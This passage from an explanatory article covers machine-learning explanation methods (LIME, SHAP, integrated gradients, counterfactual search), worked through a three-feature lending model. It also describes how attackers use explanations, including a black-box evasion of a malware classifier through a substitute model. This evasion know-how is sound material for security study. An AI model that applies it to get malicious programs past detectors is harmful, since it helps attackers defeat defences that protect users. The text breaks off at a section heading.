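# Model-agnostic and model-specific explanation methods, and why attacks on a single input need local explanations

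## What do local, global, model-agnostic and model-specific mean?

Explanation methods in machine learning identify which parts of an input led a model to its output. Researchers developed them because many of the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to read. A bank that turns down a loan may have to give the applicant a reason, and an engineer whose model makes an odd mistake wants to know what caused it. Attackers can use the same information, since knowing which properties of a malicious program set off a virus scanner helps them get the program past it.

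Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as "malicious" and "harmless". A classifier receives each input as a list of numbers called features, such as a file's size or the number of functions it imports, and computes a score from them. It labels the file malicious if the score is at or above a decision threshold, and harmless if the score is below it. Explanation methods usually explain the score, while an attacker mostly cares about getting it below the threshold. Even a large drop in the score doesn't help the attacker if the score stays above the threshold.

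Real classifiers can be so large that nobody can trace a decision through them by hand. The one attacked in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) reads 2,381 features of a Windows program file and runs them through 100 decision trees. It therefore helps to think with a much smaller model.

### A lender with three features

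Suppose a lender scores the risk of each loan application from three features, each of them 0 or 1. The feature x1 is 1 if the applicant is an existing customer, x2 is 1 if the applicant has missed payments, and x3 is 1 if references are missing. The score is

f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·(1 − x1)·x3

and the lender refuses any application that scores 1.5 or more.

The score is 3·x2 for an existing customer (x1 = 1) and 2·x3 for a newcomer (x1 = 0), because x1 sets the other term to zero. Applicant A is an existing customer with missed payments and missing references, so A's features are (1,1,1) and the score is 3. Applicant B is a newcomer with the same two problems, so B's features are (0,1,1) and the score is 2. The lender refuses both. Neither applicant can change x1, which records whether they are already a customer.

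An explanation method can still be useful when the formula is known, because applicants do not normally see the formula, and with 2,381 features it would not help them much if they did.

### One input or a whole dataset

Rosenberg and colleagues define an explanation method in a way that fits most of the methods attackers use. It is a function A(m, v) that takes a model m and the feature vector v of one input, and returns a vector with one weight per feature. A higher weight means that the feature had more impact on how m classified v. For the lender, A(f, (1,1,1)) would be three numbers about applicant A, and A(f, (0,1,1)) would be three numbers about applicant B. The model is the same, but the weights may differ because v differs. Such a list of weights is called a feature attribution, and an explanation of the output for one input is called a local explanation.

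The definition doesn't specify what "impact" means, and the meaning varies between methods. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the weights can be positive or negative. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adds a third argument, a baseline, which is a reference input where the prediction is neutral, such as an all-black picture for a network that recognises objects. Its attribution measures what each feature contributed to the output relative to that baseline. Two methods can therefore give different weights for the same m and v without either being wrong, because they measure different quantities.

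A global explanation has no v in it. It describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, often as a single ranking of the features. Permutation importance is probably the easiest one to follow, and scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of a widely used programming library, sets out the steps:

1. Measure how well the model does on a dataset with known answers, for instance its accuracy. Call this s.
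2. Take one feature's column in the dataset and shuffle it, so that every row gets some other row's value for that feature. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Measure the model's performance again on the spoiled data. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.
4. The feature's importance is s minus that average. Do the same for every other feature.

In the guide's example, a simple linear model predicts how a patient's diabetes will progress from about ten measurements. It scores 0.356 on patients outside its training data, where 1 is perfect, and shuffling the body-mass-index column lowers that score by 0.176. Statisticians first used this idea for random forests. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it for any prediction model as the model's expected error with the feature shuffled, divided by its expected error without shuffling.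 A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

If the lender ran this procedure on a thousand past applications, it would get three numbers, which would be the same for applicant A, applicant B and everyone else.

Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that many local explanations can be combined into a global picture, and that someone who understood a model globally could explain any single prediction. Explaining a prediction that way requires full understanding of the model, and a ranking falls well short of that. The lender's formula is a complete global description and accounts for A and B, but the three averaged numbers do not, because averaging hides the switch. Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point that features that matter globally may not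 matter for a given input, and vice versa.

### What the method needs from the model

The second distinction is about what information a method uses. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. A model-specific method uses the internals of one family of models, for example the weights of a linear model or the cut-off values in a decision tree. Carrillo and colleagues treat scope (local or global) and generality (agnostic or specific) as separate classifications. So do Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, and Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute. Methods exist for all four combinations of scope and generality.

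| | Local (one input) | Global (a whole dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-agnostic** | LIME | Permutation importance |
| **Model-specific** | Integrated gradients | Split-based importance in tree ensembles |

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one input and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up a neural network's gradients (how steeply the output changes with each feature) along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Permutation importance needs a dataset and the model's outputs, but no access to the model's internals.

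Unlike the other methods, split-based importance takes almost no computation beyond training the model. A decision tree sorts inputs by a chain of tests, called splits, each on one feature. The training algorithm picks splits that reduce impurity, a measure of how mixed the resulting groups are. A feature's importance is the total drop in impurity from every split on that feature, across all the trees. This can't be calculated for a neural network, which has no splits.

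The two global methods can disagree about the same forest. According to scikit-learn, split-based importance favours features with many possible values over yes-or-no features, and it can rate a feature highly when the model has merely overfitted to it, learning a pattern that holds only in the training data. Permutation importance avoids the bias towards many-valued features, and an analyst can get round the overfitting problem by computing it on fresh data. However, it can underrate correlated features. If two features carry much the same information and the analyst shuffles one, the model can still use the other, so both appear unimportant. On a breast-cancer dataset full of such features, someone reading the results naively would conclude that no feature matters.

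Some methods fit more than one category. The best-known is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), lists SHAP as a local method whose results can be aggregated globally, with both model-agnostic and model-specific variants. Surveys sometimes classify the same method differently. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output score backwards through the layers to the input features. Bodria and colleagues label it model-agnostic, while Carrillo and colleagues put it among the methods for image networks. Carrillo and colleagues seem right, because the method cannot run without access to the layers.

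### "Model-agnostic" and "black-box"

People often use these two terms interchangeably. *SoK*, an earlier survey of the same type by Noppel and Wressnegger, uses "black box explanations" for methods that consider only inputs and outputs, and "white box explanations" for methods that use the model's parameters. Bodria and colleagues instead use "black-box model" for a model whose logic is too opaque for people to follow, even if its owner has all the parameters.

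In security, "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much the attacker knows about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send queries and get back labels or confidence scores. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, for instance, or know which features the model uses.

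"Model-agnostic" describes an explanation method, while "black-box" describes a user's access to the model. Someone with white-box access can read the model's structure and parameters, and someone with black-box access can only query it. Many developers with white-box access use LIME, a model-agnostic method. An attacker with black-box access can also run LIME on the target, provided the target answers enough queries.

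An attacker with black-box access can also use a model-specific method. Rosenberg and colleagues did this in their attack on the set of 100 decision trees. They assumed that the attacker could not see the target's type, architecture or training data but could guess some of the features. The attacker trains a substitute model, in their case a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and runs explanation methods for neural networks on it. The m in the definition's A(m, v) is therefore the substitute, not the target.

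This only works if the two models give weight to similar features for the input. Rosenberg and colleagues call that property transferability of explainability and argue that it holds across architectures. Their claim is empirical and calls for some caution because, as Fisher and colleagues stress, several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. A substitute that matches the target's accuracy may therefore rely on different features than the target does.

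Even as a description of access, "black-box" is ambiguous. Oksuz and colleagues complain that researchers use it both for a service that returns only a label and for one that returns the full gradient of its output with every answer. If the hidden model is linear, a single gradient reveals all of its weights. Oksuz and colleagues therefore record what the attacker knows about the model separately from how the attacker gets explanations. The attacker may receive them from the service, derive them from ordinary predictions, or obtain a report that the service made for somebody else, and switching off the service's explanations prevents only the first.

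### The attacks

Four kinds of attack come up repeatedly in this literature.

- **Evasion:** the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it.
- **Backdoor:** the attacker tampers with training so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later forces an output of the attacker's choice.
- **Membership inference:** the attacker works out whether a given record was in the model's training data.
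- **Model extraction:** the attacker recovers a hidden model's details, or trains a copy that behaves like it.

These attacks happen at different points in a model's life and require different capabilities. Evasion, membership inference and extraction all target a finished model. A backdoor attacker has to interfere earlier, and Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs the model receives later. In the lending example, applicant B would be attempting evasion if they doctored the application until the score fell below 1.5, and a competitor would be attempting extraction if it tried to reconstruct the formula from the lender's decisions.

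An attacker can use an explanation in any of these attacks to learn something about the model or the data, and then act on it. Noppel and Wressnegger survey different attacks, in which the attacker falsifies the explanation by manipulating the input, the model or the system around it. A lender might do this to hide its model's bias from an auditor. The victim of such an attack is whoever believes the explanation, whereas an attacker who uses explanations as a tool needs them to be accurate. Oksuz and colleagues make the same distinction, and exclude attacks that manipulate an explanation without aiming to extract the model or expose private data.

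## How can a method explain a classifier it knows nothing about?

Someone who can only query a classifier can still learn a lot by changing the input and watching the output. If removing the missed payments from applicant A's file lowers the risk score from 3 to 0, then missed payments matter to A's refusal. But a feature's effect usually depends on the other features, so LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used model-agnostic methods, try many combinations of changes and fit a simple model to the results. Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.

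### LIME

In LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the input into parts a person can recognise, because the classifier's own features may mean nothing to a person. The parts are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in an image. The divided input, x′, is a row with a 1 for each part. Changing a 1 to a 0 deletes that word or greys out that patch. LIME then takes four steps.

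1. **Perturb the input.** Make N altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
2. **Query the model.** Record the classifier's score f(z) for every copy z.
3. **Weight the copies by closeness.** A copy at distance D(x, z) from the original input x gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
4. **Fit a sparse linear model.** Find the linear model g, with at most K non-zero weights, that best predicts the recorded scores. Errors on close copies count for more. The weights of g are the explanation.

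Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ]

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros describing copy z. The sum measures how badly g predicts the classifier near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's experiments, the penalty is zero for a model with up to K weights and infinite for a model with more. Finding the best K features exactly is too slow, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then refits the model on those features alone.

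The function π is the kernel, and σ is its width. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 counts 0.37 times as much as the original input, and a copy at distance 2 counts 0.02 times as much. If σ is 0.25, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of about one ten-millionth, so it has almost no effect. If σ is very large, all copies count about equally. The mathematics does not determine the right width. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as ¾·√n, where n is the number of features.

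For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on posts outside its training data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy.

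Explaining a prediction by switching parts of the input on and off and fitting a linear model to the results can fail in two ways. First, the parts may be the wrong ones. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible, so switching patches on and off can't explain the label. Second, if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input x, no linear model will describe it well there.

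### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel and penalty are chosen for convenience. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) propose a principled replacement based on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a payout among players. The features are the players, the classifier's output is the payout, and each feature's share is its SHAP value.

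Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are "present". The Shapley value of feature i, out of M features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. An easier way to think of it is to add the features one at a time in a random order and note how much the output changes when i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders, and the fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

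Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. *Local accuracy* means that the numbers plus a starting value add up to the model's output for the input. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, its number doesn't go down. With its usual kernel and penalty, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

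The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and most classifiers require a value for every feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common ways to represent an absent feature. An analyst can substitute its value from one fixed baseline input, average over its values in a set of reference inputs, or average over values that are plausible given the features still present. The two averages agree only if the features are independent of each other. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the average over plausible values, but this average is hard to estimate, and in practice they often assume independence.

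Exact computation is slow because it requires evaluating v for every possible set of features. Each of the M features is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2^M sets. Ten features require 1,024 evaluations, and thirty require about a billion. For the malware classifier with 2,381 features that Rosenberg and colleagues attacked, the number of sets has 717 digits. Averaging over 100 reference inputs would also turn each evaluation into 100 queries.

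KernelSHAP gets round this with LIME's own machinery. Lundberg and Lee show that a weighted linear regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and weights a set of s features by

π = (M − 1) / [ (M choose s)·s·(M − s) ]

The Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the classifier's output at both ends. In between, the weight is largest for sets nearly empty or nearly full. With 15 features, a set of one feature gets a weight of 1/15 and a set of seven gets about 1/26,000. LIME's kernel gives the most weight to copies that resemble the input, whereas the Shapley kernel gives the same weight to a copy with one feature left as to a copy with one feature missing. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of the sets, fits the regression to them, and returns the coefficients as estimates of the Shapley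 values. TreeSHAP, for tree models, and GradientSHAP, for neural networks, also use the model's internals.

### Eight queries about applicant A

We can do all of this by hand because the lender's model is small. The baseline is (0,0,0), a newcomer with no missed payments and no missing references. Applicant A is (1,1,1), so there are 2³ = 8 combinations to query.

| Query (x1, x2, x3) | Features changed from A | Score |
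|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 3 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0,0,0) | 3 | 0 |

With three features, the fraction in the Shapley formula is 1/3 when a feature arrives first or last and 1/6 for each of the two ways of arriving second. Take x1, which records whether A is an existing customer. Arriving first, it changes the score from 0 to 0. Arriving after x2, it raises the score from 0 to 3. Arriving after x3, it lowers the score from 2 to 0, and arriving last it raises the score from 2 to 3. The same procedure for the other two features gives:

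- φ1 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·3 + (1/6)·(−2) + (1/3)·1 = 0.5
- φ2 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·3 + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·3 = 1.5
- φ3 = (1/3)·2 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·2 + (1/3)·0 = 1.0

They add up to 3, the difference between A's score and the baseline's.

Now run LIME on the same eight queries, with K = 3 so that it keeps every feature. If all eight count equally, each weight is the average score with the feature on minus the average score with it off:

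- x1: (3 + 0 + 3 + 0)/4 − (2 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5
- x2: (3 + 2 + 3 + 0)/4 − (0 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5
- x3: (3 + 2 + 0 + 2)/4 − (3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.0

These scores match the Shapley values, but only because no term in the lender's formula involves more than two features. If the score were 3·x1·x2·x3, each feature would have a Shapley value of 1 and an equal-weight LIME score of 0.75.

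With a very narrow kernel, the only queries that still matter are A and the three that differ from A in one feature. A linear model with a constant and three weights can pass through all four points exactly, so each weight is simply the drop in score when that feature alone goes to zero:

- x1: 3 − 2 = 1
- x2: 3 − 0 = 3
- x3: 3 − 3 = 0

Intermediate widths give intermediate results. The default width for three features is about 1.3, and the table shows the results for that width, using the kernel formula above and Euclidean distance.

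| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| LIME, width 1.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 0.71 | 3.29 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The model, the applicant and the queries are the same in every row, so the kernel determines what the numbers measure. Shapley values measure *baseline contribution*, which is how much of the gap between A and the baseline is credited to each feature. The narrow kernel measures *neighbourhood sensitivity*, which is how the score moves if one feature of A changes and the others stay the same. Shapley values give missing references a third of the credit, because missing references raise a newcomer's score and the average includes combinations in which A is a newcomer. The narrow kernel gives them none, because A is an existing customer and the lender ignores existing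 customers' references.

For applicant B, who is (0,1,1), the Shapley values are 0, 0 and 2. LIME gives the same three numbers at any width, because the score for a newcomer is 2·x3, and every kernel fits a straight line equally well. The value for x1 is 0 only because B and the baseline both have x1 = 0, so none of the queries changed it. Changing it to 1 would raise B's score from 2 to 3.

### Counterfactual search

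A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different decision. For applicant A the nearest one is (1,0,1), the same applicant without the missed payments, which scores 0, below the lender's threshold of 1.5. For applicant B it is (0,1,0), the same applicant with references. A counterfactual doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to the decision, but it gives values that would change the outcome, and finding one requires only the classifier's labels.

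With three yes-or-no features a program can check every possibility. With dozens of continuous features it needs a search strategy, and Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proposed one called Growing Spheres. It looks for the input e with a different label from x that has the lowest cost

c(x, e) = (straight-line distance from x to e) + γ·(number of features that differ)

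where γ sets how much a short list of changes matters. The algorithm handles the two parts of the cost one after the other.

1. Generate n random points in a small ball around x and query the classifier on each. If any point gets a different label, halve the radius and repeat until none does.
2. Search outwards in thin shells, with n random points in each, until a point with a different label turns up. Keep the closest such point.
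3. Find the feature that this point changes least, and set it back to its original value. Repeat for as long as the label stays different.

Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that used 58 features to predict whether a news article on the website Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article that the classifier predicted would be "not popular", the explanation involved only two features. The prediction would change if the least-shared Mashable article linked from that article had 2,016 more shares and a measure of that article's keyword popularity were 913 higher.

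Laugel and colleagues generated 10,000 points per shell and started with a radius of 0.001, so the search could need around a million queries to reach a boundary at a distance of 0.1. They accept that the points may be unrealistic, because they aim to describe the classifier, whether or not it represents the world accurately.

### Cost, instability and poor fit

LIME needs fewer queries than that, but still thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples, which took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes. An outsider may also face fees or limits on queries. If the service supplies the explanation itself, the outsider needs only one query. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for LIME and Growing Spheres.

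Most recent work on Shapley values tries to get better estimates from the same number of queries. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to KernelSHAP's linear model and reports more accurate estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the differences between each set of features and its complement. In the lender's case, that means four differences in place of eight scores. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose which sets to query next. An earlier adaptive method needed so much computation between queries that it could run for hours or days. *ShapleyOG* cuts that computation by a factor of up to 1,634. It gives better estimates than non-adaptive methods in the same total time once each query takes about a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries are allowed.

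Random sampling also makes explanations unstable. Two runs of LIME on the same input use different altered copies and can return different weights, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) raised early on. A narrow kernel makes the instability worse because only a handful of the 5,000 copies then affect the result. KernelSHAP has the same problem, and according to *Verified SHAP* (2026), it doesn't indicate how much its answers vary, so a user has to repeat the calculation to find out. A hundred repetitions took between two and six minutes on three small tabular datasets.

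The linear model may also fit badly. The equal-weight model for applicant A accounts for only about half of the variation in the eight scores. For (1,0,1) it predicts 1.25, while the true score is 0. More samples wouldn't help, because these eight queries are the only possible ones. The fit is poor because a linear model can't accurately describe a classifier that acts like a switch.

Finally, switching features off one by one can produce inputs that cannot exist, such as a program file of size zero that still imports 300 functions. The training data contains nothing like this, so the classifier's output may have little to do with how it classifies real files. A model's owner can exploit this to make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) add in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* that query-only methods may miss information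 in the network's structure and parameters.

### Repairs to LIME

Some repairs to LIME replace its linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses a curve-fitting method and a different way of sampling. Its error near the input was lower than LIME's on every dataset and classifier in the study. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-based model. Both models are probably harder to reduce to one number per feature than a linear model is.

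Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) keep the linear model in *ABLE* but change where the samples come from. They argue that LIME often samples in the wrong place. If the input is far from the decision boundary, nearly all of its altered copies get the same label, and a linear model can fit them without learning where the boundary is. ABLE makes 150 slightly noisy copies of the input. It uses an algorithm from research on evasion attacks to push each copy just far enough to flip the label, then pushes the flipped point back until the original label returns. This leaves 150 pairs of points close to the boundary, on opposite sides, and ABLE fits a logistic regression (a linear model for predicting labels) to them.

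The tests covered 18 classifiers, with three kinds of neural network for each of six tabular datasets. Khadka and colleagues measured fit by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. To measure stability, they added a little noise to the input and compared the top five features before and after. A stability score of 1 means the top five stayed the same.

| Method | Access needed | Fit (R²) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
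|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1–0.2 |
| ABLE, best-fitting version | Gradients | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE, fastest version | Gradients | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1–0.5 |
| ABLE, query-only version | Queries | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |

The improvement in fit is large, and even the query-only version of ABLE beats LIME on 16 of the 18 classifiers. The gain in stability is modest, and GLIME, an earlier fix that changes LIME's sampling, scores 0.903, slightly above query-only ABLE.

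The table does not compare ABLE and LIME on the same samples, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. A straight line fits a small region more easily than a large one, although widening ABLE's neighbourhood fivefold lowered its R² by only about 0.02. They also report that ABLE can work with 300 queries where LIME typically uses 5,000, but that figure is for ABLE's fastest version, which needs the network's gradients. The query-only version must find the boundary through repeated queries, so someone with black-box access gets the better fit but not the same reduction in queries.

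Unrealistic inputs are harder to fix without extra information. CALIME generates altered copies that respect cause-and-effect relationships between features, but it needs a reference dataset to learn those relationships, and an outsider may not have one. In tests by Khadka and colleagues, CALIME's fit of 0.612 was better than LIME's, but its stability was only 0.435 and it took nearly a minute per explanation.

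### Language models behind an interface

Many large language models are available only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, so researchers have adapted these methods to them. The adapted methods switch off words or sentences of the prompt. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) presents the most direct adaptation, which fits an interpretable model to the results of many altered prompts, much as LIME does.

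Shapley values require a numerical output, so the analyst has to convert a language model's answer into a number. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) scores each answer by its similarity to the full prompt's answer, then computes Shapley values from the scores. Unlike most classifiers, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. This causes a problem because the Shapley formula adds the value of each intermediate set in one place and subtracts it in another, and the two must cancel for the Shapley values to add up correctly. Scores from two separate answers generally don't cancel. *llmSHAP* therefore stores the first answer for each set and reuses it, which also saves queries. The Shapley values then add up correctly, but they still depend on which answers the model happened to give first.

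They also consider removing one part at a time and leaving the rest in place, which takes little computation. LIME did this to applicant A with a very narrow kernel, and both have the same problem. If an answer needs two sentences together, removing either one destroys the answer, so each sentence gets full credit and the total is double what it should be.

Such interactions are common in language, and methods that give each word a separate number miss them. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides random selections of words, fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs, and reads the important combinations off the trees. Its predictions of the model's output were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear model, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. An earlier method for finding combinations needed about 20,000 queries for a prompt with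 100 parts, and *ProxySPEX* matched it with roughly a tenth as many. However, it works from numerical outputs, such as the probability that the model gives to its original answer, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids most of the queries by using a second model. The method queries the closed model once to get its answer. A smaller open model then calculates how probable that answer is under many altered prompts, and a LIME-style regression turns the probabilities into weights. On 50 exam questions in which people had marked words as influential, the method ranked a marked word above an unmarked one 56% of the time, against 43% for an earlier method that queried the closed model again for every altered prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so neither result is impressive. The weights also describe how the open model scores the answer,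 and the closed model may have relied on different words.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only text. It collects many prompts and answers from the target model and trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The method then uses that network to train a second one, which picks out the prompt sentences that a given sentence of the answer depends on. Once trained, the second network can explain a new answer without querying the target, but the training has to be repeated for every target model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the results as observational, because learning which prompt sentences tend to go with which answers doesn't show that removing a sentence would change the answer.

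## What do methods built for one kind of model gain from looking inside?

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate how a classifier's output changes when its input changes by running it on thousands of altered inputs, which leaves random noise in the estimate. Someone with white-box access can often calculate the effect from the model's weights or splits instead. The calculation depends on the model's structure, so neural networks and decision trees need different methods.

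### Gradients

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. Each step has a slope almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives the slope of the final score with respect to every input feature. These slopes form the gradient, which a computer can calculate in one pass from the output back to the input. Someone who can only query the model could estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly, but for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels that would take at least 10,000 extra queries.

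The lender's formula also has a gradient if we treat its three features as continuous numbers:

- ∂f/∂x1 = 3·x2 − 2·x3
- ∂f/∂x2 = 3·x1
- ∂f/∂x3 = 2·(1 − x1)

The gradient is (1, 3, 0) at applicant A, whose features are (1, 1, 1), and (1, 0, 2) at applicant B, whose features are (0, 1, 1). These numbers measure how sensitive the score is to small changes around each applicant, and A's are the same as LIME's with a very narrow kernel. B's gradient shows that becoming an existing customer would raise the score, which LIME's explanation did not show.

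Gradients miss a feature's contribution when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature and the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score is 1 only because of x. A popular variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the result here is still zero.

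Removing one feature at a time can fail for the same reason. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output stops changing once two inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, so both look irrelevant.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients get round the flat region by adding up the slopes along the whole line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

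IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled. For applicant A and the baseline (0,0,0), the point at fraction α is (α, α, α). Putting that into the three slopes gives:

- x1: ∫₀¹ (3α − 2α) dα = 0.5
- x2: ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 1.5
- x3: ∫₀¹ 2(1 − α) dα = 1.0

The three numbers add up to 3, which is A's score minus the baseline's score. The numbers always add up to this difference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For B, the point is (0, α, α) and the result is (0, 0, 2).

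A real network's integral has no simple formula, so a computer adds up the slopes at evenly spaced points. With ten points, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues gives A the values 0.55, 1.65 and 0.90. These add up to 3.1, so the user can see that ten points are too few. Using 20 to 300 points usually brings the error within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

The choice of baseline is harder to check. Sundararajan and colleagues say the baseline should contain no signal, as well as produce a neutral prediction. Someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, but if that picture were the baseline, traces of it would show up in the explanation.

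The choice of baseline also determines what the attributions measure. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests explaining a refused loan application with a baseline that matches it on everything the applicant can't change. For A, this means keeping x1 = 1, so the baseline is (1,0,0). Integrated gradients then give (0, 3, 0), with all the credit going to the missed payments and none to the missing references.

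### Why they match the Shapley values here

Integrated gradients from (0,0,0) gave A exactly the Shapley values from the previous section. To see why, multiply out the lender's formula:

f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3 − 2·x1·x3

Every term is a constant times a product of different features, none squared. With a baseline of zeros, both methods divide such a term equally among its features. The first term gives 1.5 each to x1 and x2, the second gives 2 to x3, and the third subtracts 1 each from x1 and x3. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree for all sums of such products, whatever the baseline.

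Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ for other functions. Suppose the lender's formula had 3·x1·x2² in place of 3·x1·x2. Real applicants have only zeros and ones, which squaring doesn't change, so all eight scores would stay the same. The Shapley values would stay at (0.5, 1.5, 1.0), because they depend only on those scores. Integrated gradients would change to (0, 2, 1), and the plain gradient at A would change from (1, 3, 0) to (1, 6, 0). Both gradient methods depend on the formula at points such as x2 = 0.5, a value no applicant can have. The slope of 6 is also misleading, since removing A's missed payments still lowers the score by only 3.

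Sundararajan and Najmi treat the baseline and the input as opposite corners of a cube. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal between them, while Shapley values average over all the routes along the edges. For min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, the smaller feature, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

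The gap may often be small. Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on simulated data, compared the two attributions for 100 inputs, and found the differences "not excessively big". They recommend Shapley values mainly because those also work for trees.

### Sending the score back through the layers

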